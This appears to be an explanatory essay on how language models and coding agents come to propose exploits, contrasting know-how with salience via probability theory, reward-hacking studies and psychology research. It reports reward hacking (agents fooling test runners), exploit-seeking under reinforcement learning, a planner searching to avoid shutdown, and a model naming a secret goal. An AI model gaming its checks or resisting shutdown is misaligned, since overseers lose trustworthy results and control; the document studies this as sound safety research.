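# Knowing an exploit and proposing it: know-how, salience and conditional probability in language models

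## What it means to know an exploit, to think of it and to propose it

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, write programs and run them. Programmers often ask such an agent to write a function, run the tests that come with it, and report back when they all pass. Sometimes the test runner, the program that executes the tests and counts the passes, has a flaw that lets it report that every test passed when the function does not work. The agent can usually explain how someone could fool a test runner if asked, but when given the programming job, it will normally just write the function.

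An exploit is an action that gets the measured result, or gets past a restriction, in a way the task-setter did not intend, such as fooling the test runner. Security manuals, bug reports and stories about students who cheat are full of exploits, and a model trained on such writing learns about them. The model's know-how is its ability to recognise, explain or carry out an exploit when someone asks it directly. This is different from how likely it is to suggest or use the exploit in the middle of a job, which depends on the job.

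### How a language model arrives at a plan

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the book's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, the software draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the model continues with "all the" about a third of the time (0.44 × 0.77). Real models do the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

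A plan or a command to open a file is a longer continuation, so in any context the model has some probability of proposing each possible plan or action before anything selects among them. These probabilities are its proposal distribution, and P(h | c) is the probability that it proposes exploit h in context c.

The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The model gains knowledge as a by-product, because a model that predicts well what follows "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic. They explain question answering in the same way. The training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a probable continuation of a question. The same explanation applies to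 the coding agent. It knows how to fool test runners whether it is asked about that or asked for a sorting function, but the probable continuation is an explanation of how to do it in the first context and a sorting function in the second.

Developers then adjust the pretrained model, a stage the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls post-training. This includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. For mathematics and code, the score often comes from an automatic check. Reinforcement learning does not need an example of the behaviour it strengthens, because it reinforces any output that scores well, including things the developers would not have wanted.

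Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to judge a task while failing to do what the task was for. It is possible because an automatic check only approximates what the developers want. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) defines hacks precisely enough to count them. A solution *a* to a programming task *x* has a proxy reward R(x, a), the share of tests it passes in an incomplete suite with known weaknesses, and a gold reward R*(x, a), the share it passes in a complete suite. The solution is a hack when R is at least 0.8 and R* is below 0.1. The definition uses only these two scores, so it applies whether or not the model represented the solution as cheating. It is also narrower than the word "exploit", since getting past an access restriction may not affect any score.

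A model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

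The context changes as the agent works. By the twentieth call, it contains the files the agent has opened, the error messages it has received and some of the model's earlier reasoning. An exploit that was very improbable when the user typed the request may become more probable after three failed attempts and a look at the test runner's code. Finding out whether it does, and by how much, requires experiments.

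### Four steps from know-how to use

In the flawed test runner example, the agent *knows* the exploit if it can explain the flaw, or spot it in finished code, when asked. The exploit *comes up* if the agent generates the idea while working on the function, perhaps as a line in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. The agent *puts the exploit forward* when it offers the idea as a plan or picks it as its next action. It *carries out* the exploit when the action runs and the test runner reports passes for a function that does not work. Salience concerns the second step. It is how readily an option comes up unprompted in a given context, as distinct from whether the model has the know-how.

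An agent can stop at any of these steps. In an experiment in *Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026), an agent told to list every file on the system found a planted shortcut and did not use it. Each step also needs its own kind of evidence.

Direct questions measure know-how. Beigi and colleagues give their model a finished solution and ask whether it is correct, whether the checker would accept it, and what gap in the checker would explain that. These questions bring up the exploit, so the model cannot overlook it, and its answers do not measure how often it would have thought of the exploit unprompted.

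Salience is harder to measure. Researchers can ask an open question and record what the model mentions first, or read its chain of thought for ideas nobody asked about. But the chain of thought is an incomplete record. Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the recognition of exploit mechanisms that models showed under direct questioning was missing from it. They take this as a sign that chains of thought understate what goes on inside the model. That is plausible, though part of the gap could be exploits that the model recognises when asked and had not thought of before.

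The most direct way to test the third step is to give the model a choice. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) argue that most safety tests check only what a model "can do", and they designed *PropensityBench* to measure what it "would do". Their agent gets two simulated tools that complete the same task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explicitly warn against the harmful tool and state its consequences. Calls to the safe tool return errors, and the test measures whether the agent then turns to the harmful one. Since either tool would complete the task, a difference in skill cannot explain the choice. But the design skips the second step, because the agent is given the harmful option from the start. A model that would never have thought of that option in ordinary work could still choose it here. The rates also come from a rather particular context, in which the safe tool keeps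 failing.

Most of the evidence on framing, the task and reinforcement learning comes from agents or models that actually produce solutions, so it bears on the fourth step. These studies usually report an exploit rate, the share of runs in which the exploit is used, but they define exploit use very differently. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairs, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A run that scores at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, a category that includes actions such as probing for solution files and mostly covers actions that made no difference to the outcome. A run that scores at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, meaning that the agent had a strategy for passing the checks instead of making the intended repair. If it also earned the award, it counts as a successful exploit. The same set of runs therefore has three different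 exploit rates, depending on which definition is used.

Mouzouni's count is looser in one respect, because it classes a run as exploitation if any tool call mentions a keyword from a list tied to the planted flaw. An agent that opens the suspicious file, closes it and then writes the function honestly would count. His rates are best read as measuring how often agents pursue the shortcut, and they may overstate how often agents faked a result.

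Reports from deployments cover the fourth step too, but only for exploits that somebody noticed. These reports leave out ideas the model considered but did not pursue, unless the developer kept the reasoning logs. Experiments that alter the training text can add know-how and raise salience at the same time, so a later rise in exploits does not show which change caused it.

The wider literature mostly makes do with two categories. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a code-writing model, distinguishes capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the distinction into formulas. For a capability, the chance of success only goes up:

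P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, so success is likely only when the model's tendency is neither too weak nor too strong.

Exploits seem to fit this picture. An agent asked to find security flaws fails if it never looks for unintended routes, while an agent asked to write a sorting function fails if it takes one. However, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four other propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. For those, propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The word "propensity" is also a little coarse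 for exploits, because a low propensity could mean that the agent rarely thinks of an exploit or that it often thinks of one but doesn't pursue it.

### Two mistaken inferences

Two arguments about exploits in training text are common, and they point in opposite directions.

One runs: the model has read about exploits, so it will use them. This treats know-how as if it were use. The coding agent that can explain the flaw and writes the function anyway is a counterexample, and a controlled one exists as well. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already hacking to the gold reward, its hacks almost disappeared, while direct questions went on drawing out the same know-how. (The hacks returned quickly once the flawed reward did, so the know-how was hardly irrelevant.)

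The other argument, that a model will not use exploits because they are a tiny part of its training text, does not follow. It relies on corpus prevalence, the share of the training text that describes or discusses exploits, which is an average over every kind of context. An example from Jurafsky and Martin, who use it for another purpose, shows the problem. "Charles" is a tiny share of the words in any large collection of English, but a good model should expect it after the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. If writing about exploits is concentrated in certain contexts, a model may propose exploits readily in those contexts and almost never elsewhere, whatever the overall share. Reinforcement learning can then make the model more likely to propose them without any new text about exploits.

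The conclusions are sometimes true, but they do not follow from the contents of the training text. Some models use exploits they have read about, and others have never done so in any recorded run.

### Why the difference matters to someone relying on a planner

Suppose a company lets an AI system plan its own work behind a set of safeguards, and the system has never got round them. The system's plans may never include a way round the safeguards, or it may constantly generate such plans and have found none that works so far. The record is equally consistent with both, but the two kinds of planner would behave very differently if someone left a gap in the safeguards.

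*Non-Adversarial Principle*, an essay on the design of very advanced AI, argues that the only acceptable design is one in which the system does not search for a way out in the first place, with barriers such as disconnection from the internet kept as a fallback. If the safety plan is that the system searches and finds nothing, the designers are betting that they have thought of every route it might consider, and they cannot be confident of that. In terms of the four steps, the exploit should drop out before it comes up. The essay does not require the system to be ignorant of the exploit, which would be a strange thing to expect of a system trained on human writing.

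*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, accepts that a model's know-how is a hazard even if the model has no inclination to use it. It considers this a hazard of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring only to the extent that the people giving the instructions can be trusted.

The principle is hard to implement in a language model, because the model has no separate search for exploits that an engineer could switch off. It has one proposal distribution, which shifts with every line added to the context. The essay is about planners with explicit searches, and it describes the problem as hard even for them. A capable planner that searches widely for ways to fetch the coffee will by default also search for ways to avoid being shut down, because it can't fetch anything when it is off. The essay calls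 getting the first search without the second a major open problem.

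## What probability theory says about corpus prevalence and risk

Elementary probability relates corpus prevalence, a single number for the whole training text, to P(h | c), which varies with context.

### Prevalence as an average over contexts

Imagine stopping at a random point in the training text and looking at whether an exploit comes next. The chance that one does, P(h), is a simple measure of corpus prevalence. If the corpus contains several kinds of text, this chance is an average over them:

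P(h) = Σ P(c) P(h | c)

Here c is a kind of text, which stands in for a context. P(c) is its share of the corpus, P(h | c) is how often the exploit comes next in text of that kind, and Σ means adding up the products for all the kinds. The formula is the law of total probability, which holds for any corpus.

Take an invented corpus, corpus A, with two kinds of text. Security-challenge text comes from competitions and exercises where the whole point is to get round a restriction. It makes up 0.1% of corpus A, and in it the exploit comes next 40% of the time. The other 99.9% is ordinary text, in which the exploit comes next 0.01% of the time. The prevalence is then

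P(h) = 0.001 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. Four fifths of that comes from the challenge text, despite its tiny share.

Corpus B has 10% challenge text but is otherwise the same as corpus A. The exploit still comes next 40% of the time in challenge text and 0.01% of the time in ordinary text. The exploit's overall prevalence is therefore 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 4%, which is 80 times that of corpus A. But if the context made the kind of text obvious, a perfect model of either corpus would propose the exploit 40% of the time in a challenge and 0.01% of the time in ordinary work.

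In corpus C the exploit comes next 0.05% of the time in every kind of text, so its overall prevalence is the same as in corpus A. But a perfect model of corpus C would propose the exploit 1/800 as often as a perfect model of corpus A in a clear challenge, and five times as often in ordinary work. Someone who knew only the prevalence couldn't tell which of these two models they had.

The example also bears on filtering. If a developer deleted 99% of the challenge text from corpus B, the result would be close to corpus A. Prevalence would fall from 4% to about 0.05%, and a perfect model would still propose the exploit 40% of the time in an obvious challenge. (A real model might learn less from fewer examples, which is a question for experiments on training text.)

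The weights P(c) describe the corpus, and contexts may occur in quite different proportions in the model's later use. Suppose a company gives a model trained on corpus A to its security team, and 30% of the team's requests read like challenges. The exploit would then appear in about 12% of responses (0.3 × 0.4), although it follows only 0.05% of the time in corpus A.

### How a cue shifts the probability

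Prompts do not usually come with a label for the kind of text they belong to. They contain cues, such as a turn of phrase or a file name, that are more common in one kind than in another. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a cue:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability of challenge text divided by the probability of ordinary text. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the cue is to appear in challenge text than in ordinary text.

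In corpus A the odds before any cue are 1 to 999. A cue that is 500 times likelier in challenge text raises them to 500 to 999, or about 1 to 2, so there is now a one-in-three chance that this is challenge text. The probability of the exploit becomes

P(h | cue) ≈ 0.334 × 0.4 + 0.666 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.13

The probability of the exploit rises from 0.05% to about 13%, even if the cue doesn't mention the exploit. The calculation assumes that the cue affects this probability only by indicating what kind of text it appears in. If the exploit were more common in challenge passages with the cue than in those without it, the figure would be higher.

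Prevalence does matter here. It enters through the prior, the odds before the cue, because a corpus with more challenge text starts with higher odds that any given prompt is a challenge. How much difference this makes depends on the strength of the cue, as the probabilities of the exploit in the three corpora show:

| How many times likelier the cue is in challenge text | Corpus A (0.1% challenge text) | Corpus B (10% challenge text) | Corpus C (same rate in all text) |
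|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cue) | 0.05% | 4% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 13% | 39% | 0.05% |
| 50,000 | 39% | 40% | 0.05% |

With a weak cue, the exploit is about 50 times more probable under corpus B than under corpus A, but with an overwhelming cue there is almost no difference. Prevalence therefore matters most when a prompt is ambiguous, as many are. For example, "Make these tests pass" could introduce a puzzle or a routine programming task. A developer who removed challenge text from the corpus could expect fewer exploits on prompts like that one, but about as many on prompts that are clearly challenges.

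Cues can also lower the probability of the exploit. In corpus B, a cue that is 100 times more likely in ordinary text lowers it from 4% to about 0.05%, so one strong sign of routine work cancels the whole difference in prevalence between corpus B and corpus A.

### Why a language model might work this way

The calculation describes an ideal predictor of its corpus. There are reasons to think that real language models approximate one, at least before post-training.

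Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, set out to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large language model, gives "Polish" the highest probability. Their explanation starts from the fact that documents hang together. A biography goes on being a biography, so a model can only predict it well by working out from the text so far what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues write the resulting prediction as

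p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A concept is a hidden property of the document, such as being a biography, and the integral is a sum over all possible concepts. If the concept is either "challenge text" or "ordinary text" and the output is the exploit, the integral is the cue calculation for corpus A.

They then prove a result for an idealised corpus, in which simple random processes generate the documents. As the prompt gains examples, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially, provided the right concept is different enough from the others. The right concept eventually ends up with nearly all the weight, however rare it was, as long as its prior was not zero. The proof assumes that the model has fitted the corpus exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the corpus, and neither assumption holds exactly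 for real models and prompts.

Experiments on real models also provide evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in the style of a particular personality, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the matching answer to a new question. As they added examples, this probability rose slowly, then sharply, then levelled off.

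Updating odds produces this kind of curve. In corpus A, one cue that is 500 times likelier in challenge text moves the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 2, and a second, independent cue of the same strength moves them to about 250 to 1. The exploit's probability rises from 0.05% to 13% and then to nearly 40%, and a third cue would add almost nothing. Bigelow and colleagues fitted such a formula to part of their data, and it predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. They chose mostly personalities that post-training suppresses, so the results also suggest that enough context can overcome a low prior. However, each extra example moved the odds less than the one before, whereas in the simple calculation independent pieces of evidence all count in full.

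Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not drift, on average, in any direction as it extends the data with its own predictions. They found violations of this condition, called the martingale property, in three experiments. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

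Both findings can be right, because a curve can have the right shape even when the probabilities behind it fail an exact consistency check. For exploits, the cue calculation is therefore a guide to the direction and rough size of an effect, but it would be unwise to use it to forecast an exploit rate to the nearest percentage point.

### Who is writing

The hidden property of a document is often its author. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word infers some of the beliefs and goals of whoever is likely to have written the text so far. He demonstrates this with a toy encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without labels showing who wrote which.

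The encyclopaedia contradicts itself, but most of the articles the network generated kept to one author's beliefs. About 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the type who believes everything. Andreas could infer the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy five statements into an article.

In another example from Andreas, a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone has ever written that rutabagas are sentient, but a good model must continue this text as a believer would. The belief's rarity in the corpus no longer matters much, because the context has already established that the author holds it. Similarly, a prompt that reads like the writing of someone looking for loopholes makes loopholes a probable continuation, however rare such people are in the training text.

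Andreas finds a measurable version of this in earlier work by Lin and colleagues on questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt. The rate rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included information about the facts in the questions, so the models' knowledge was the same throughout. Andreas is fairly cautious about how much this shows. Even with the professor prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong, and he thinks current models represent only small parts of an author's beliefs and goals.

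In a conversation, the "author" of the model's words is a character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as improvising, with many characters possible at once and the conversation narrowing them down. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person picks an object at the start, but a language model doesn't, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, an agent halfway through a coding job may have settled very little about whether it is playing a programmer who cuts corners. If so, it could cut corners in one run from that point and not in another.

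Shanahan and colleagues also point out that the training text is full of stories about AI systems that turn on people to protect themselves. When a conversation comes to resemble such a story, a language model is more likely to continue it in that way, whether or not the user intended it.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this view to post-trained models. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how a training example will affect the model, it then helps to ask what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, which would explain why training on such code can make a model express hostile views on unrelated subjects.

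Marks and colleagues also give an example of a prompt eliciting a very rare kind of text. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the line by giving the goal as making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, which must be a tiny share of any training corpus. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. More likely, the model drew on what people have written about AIs with secret goals and filled in a typical one.

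### Post-trained models do not sample from the corpus

One objection is that the arithmetic applies to models that imitate their training text, while the models people use have also been post-trained. Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss models without post-training, and say its effect on their account is unclear.

The evidence gives the objection considerable support. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' confidence in their answers matches how often the answers are right. They asked a model the same question many times, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but reinforcement learning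 systematically broke this calibration.

Their explanation of the good calibration also applies to exploits, though they did not test it on them. If a pretrained model gave an exploit a probability of 10% in a kind of text where it follows 40% of the time, simply raising that probability would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. But reasoning step by step before answering also spoiled calibration, even in models with no post-training. Agents usually reason before they act, so the probability that an agent arrives at an exploit may differ from the corpus frequency for that reason alone.

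*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores outputs by human preference, predicted ordinary text consistently worse than the pretrained models they came from. Further training on text prediction did not fully restore this ability.

So a developer cannot read a post-trained model's P(h | c) off the corpus. It does not follow that the corpus has stopped mattering. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They show that the best possible outcome of this training is

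new P(x) = old P(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is an output, r(x) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For an exploit h and an honest solution s, this gives

new P(h) / new P(s) = old P(h) / old P(s) × exp((r(h) − r(s)) / β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the cue. Training multiplies the old odds, so they still affect the new ones.

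Suppose the exploit has a probability of 0.01% after pretraining, passing the tests gives a reward of 1, failing gives 0, and β is 0.1. A pass then multiplies an output's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If every honest attempt fails, the exploit's probability rises to about 69%. If it had started at 0.001%, it would have reached only about 18%, so the starting probability still matters a lot. If one honest attempt in ten passes, an exploit that starts at 0.01% reaches only 0.1%, because the honest solutions that pass get the same boost and were a thousand times more common to begin with. These figures are the end points of ideal training, and a real training run may never sample the rare successes it needs to reach them.

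*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole course of action, not just single answers. The result depends on the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that without one, the optimal policy in reinforcement learning puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output or outputs. If the exploit alone scores highest, a model trained for long enough without a penalty would always use it, however rare it was in the corpus. Real training falls somewhere between the penalised result and this extreme. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which otherwise endorses the Bayesian reading, notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

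Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that all post-training amounts to updating on evidence in this way. Their most striking evidence comes from a message in which a user promises to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant is to work out a dice probability, and if it lands tails, the Assistant is to help poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the underlying pretrained model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A model that only predicted what the user would write next would not be expected to favour heads. Post-training had added a preference that affected even text outside the Assistant's own turns.

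Post-training can multiply a small probability of proposing an exploit by thousands, or make the Assistant a character who doesn't propose exploits. It therefore weakens inferences about risk from an exploit's prevalence in the corpus, whether that prevalence is low or high. But P(h | c), the probability that the model proposes exploit h in context c, still varies with context after post-training, so developers have to measure it in each context.

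### Exploits that no text contains

Another objection is that a model can propose an exploit that nobody has written down. Suppose an engineer wrote the coding agent's test runner last week. No document in the corpus describes its flaw, so the prevalence of that exploit is zero. The agent may still know how test runners generally work and what sort of flaws they have, and it can read the code.

The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before. Say the agent opens the test runner's code 20% of the time, notices the flaw in 30% of those cases, and decides to use it in 10% of the cases where it has noticed. The exploit then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6%. Only the combination is new, since each step resembles something programmers do and write about.

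Models can turn facts into behaviour that their training data never demonstrates. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. This is much simpler than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, but it shows that counting demonstrations in the corpus can miss a behaviour altogether.

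A defender of the corpus-based view could reply that h should stand for a class of actions, such as getting a test runner to falsely report that a program passes its tests. That class appears in the training text even if this instance doesn't. This keeps the formula usable but weakens the idea of prevalence, because the number now depends on how broadly someone defines the class. "Finding a loophole" covers a good deal of writing about tax, sport and board games, while "exploiting this flaw in this test runner" covers nothing in the corpus. No class in between is obviously correct, so two people could honestly report very different prevalences for the same corpus.

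### When small probabilities add up

In ordinary text in corpus A, the exploit had a probability of 0.01%. Suppose an agent has the same probability of using the exploit on each of 10,000 independent attempts at ordinary tasks. The chance that it never uses the exploit is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37%, so the chance that it uses it at least once is about 63%. A developer who ran only 1,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the exploit.

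Real tasks do not all carry the same probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow for this by giving each query i its own probability pᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one occurrence in n queries is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test is unlikely to include. The highest probabilities also grow regularly enough with the number of queries to allow some forecasting. The researchers estimated the probabilities for a small set of queries, fitted a line to the ten highest, and extended it to much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests, such as requests for help making toxic chemicals, were within a factor of ten of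 the true figure. The method assumes that the queries in the test and in use are of the same kind, so a company that tested on routine coding could not rely on the forecast if it then sold the model to security teams.

The 63% depends on the attempts being independent, and they often aren't. If the exploit has a probability of 1% on one task in a hundred and zero on all the others, the average is still 0.01%. An agent that attempts 10,000 different tasks will get about 100 of the risky ones, so the chance of at least one exploit is again about 63%. If it instead attempts one randomly chosen task 10,000 times, the chance is only about 1%, because 99 tasks out of 100 carry no risk, but if the task is a risky one, it will use the exploit about 100 times. The expected number of exploits is one either way, but this type of correlation makes the agent less likely to use the exploit at all and likely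 to use it many more times if it does.

Attempts within a single job are not independent either, because each failure stays in the context. If failures make the model more likely to propose the exploit, the probability measured on first attempts will be too low for later ones, and applying it to every attempt will understate the risk.

Selection can magnify a small probability too. Suppose a program samples 16 candidate solutions from the model and keeps the one that scores best on the tests. Each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being an exploit, and an exploit always scores best. The program will then return an exploit if at least one of the 16 candidates is an exploit, which has probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The model's proposal distribution is unchanged, and someone who inspected single answers would still find an exploit in about one out of a hundred.

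Here, too, correlation lowers the figure. If the 1% is an average over tasks, with a 10% chance on one task in ten and none on the rest, the software delivers an exploit about 8% of the time. The figure depends even more on the assumption that the exploit always scores best. If half the candidates are honest solutions that pass every test, and the software picks at random among the top-scoring candidates, it delivers an exploit only about 2% of the time.

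## Studies of what comes to mind, in people and in models

Psychologists were measuring salience in people long before language models existed. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said the first, although K is more common as the third. Words that begin with K are easier to recall, and people judged them more frequent for that reason. They knew many words with K in third place, such as "make" and "like", but those words didn't come to mind when they searched their memory.

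So what comes to mind can differ from what people know and from what is common. Later experiments looked at what else shapes it, and researchers have repeated some of these experiments on language models.

### Frequency and goodness in people's first thoughts

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, used 40 everyday quantities to test whether frequency alone decides what comes to mind. One group of 100 people estimated either the averages or the ideals for 20 of them. Another 100 people entered the first number that came to mind, while a timer counted down from five seconds. For hours of television in a day, the first number to come to mind was 2.87 on average, between the 1.63 hours people considered ideal and the 3.38 they estimated as the average. If frequency alone decided what comes to mind, the first number would, on average, match the amount people consider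 typical.

The first number that came to mind was on the ideal side of the average for 29 of the 40 quantities, and between the average and the ideal for 26. The average had more influence than the ideal, with a weight of 0.77 against 0.18 in a statistical model. Some of the quantities involved rule-breaking, such as the percentage of students who cheat on a high-school exam, which people estimated at 33%, although the first number that came to mind was 19.5%. For money cheated on taxes, the first number was $350 and the estimated average was $437. However, the first number for how many times someone cheats on a partner was slightly above the average, so the shift towards the ideal is only a tendency. These participants were naming amounts of cheating, which is different from thinking of cheating as something to do.

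Bear and colleagues invented a hobby called "flubbing" so that they could control both how common and how good each amount of it was. They showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 flubbers had spent on it, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants read that more flubbing was healthier, and others that more than a few minutes was dangerous. The first number of minutes to come to mind averaged 60 in the healthy version and 34 in the dangerous one. Participants' estimates of the average differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes. When a follow-up experiment replaced the health information with irrelevant facts about the altitude at which people flubbed, the first number stayed close to the estimated average.

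They also compared two formulas for how frequency and goodness combine. In one, the probability that an amount x comes to mind depends on a weighted sum of its frequency and its goodness. In the other, it depends on their product:

P(x comes to mind) ∝ frequency(x) × goodness(x) + C

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and C is a small constant that gives every amount some chance. The product fitted the answers better, even though the sum had two more adjustable parameters. This matters for exploits because something common but bad would still come to mind fairly often under a sum, but almost never under a product if its goodness is close to zero.

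Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and similarly concluded that the actions people consider by default, before weighing their options, are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, ran nine experiments with 3,972 people to study this "pre-choice" step, in which a few good candidates come quickly to mind. As their title indicates, people use a different kind of value to choose between options than the kind that brings those options to mind.

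### Immoral options under time pressure

A person whose car breaks down on the way to the airport might call a friend or find a taxi, but few would think of hijacking the next car. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, studied whether people judge such options to be possible. Phillips (2017) describes the design in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Participants read short stories about people with problems like this and judged whether various actions were possible. Of the 144 actions, some were ordinary, some physically impossible, some immoral and some irrational, such as selling the car in exchange for a lift. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the rest had unlimited time.

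The time limit made no real difference for ordinary actions. But hurried participants called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while participants with time to reflect rarely did. Everyone presumably knew that people can hijack cars, but that knowledge was slow to affect their answers. *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) replicated the effect and found that it varied with how immoral the action was.

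Phillips and Cushman showed their participants every action, including the hijacking, so the experiment measured whether people treat an immoral option as a real possibility once someone has mentioned it, not how often they would think of it themselves. Participants dismissed immoral options that were already on the screen in nearly 40% of hurried judgements. Probably even fewer people would think of such an option unprompted than would accept it when shown, though the experiment did not test this.

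The effect may also depend on whose actions people are thinking about. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Cushman and Phillips suggest that people may switch between two ways of evaluating the world. One ignores immoral options and governs their own actions and their thoughts about people close to them. The other lets them anticipate bad behaviour by others, because it would be dangerous never to consider that anything bad could happen.

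An option's value may also matter less than these studies imply. According to Nautilus' *Why did that come to mind?*, Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips ran seven experiments with over 2,000 people and found that features typical of a category can outweigh value. In one experiment, people imagined taking children who were afraid of large animals to a zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, dangerous animals still came to mind first, and a suitable one followed a moment later.

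### First answers from a language model

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a version of the same experiment. For each of 40 quantities, they asked in separate conversations for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind, and repeated each question ten times. They measured the pull of the ideal as

α = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

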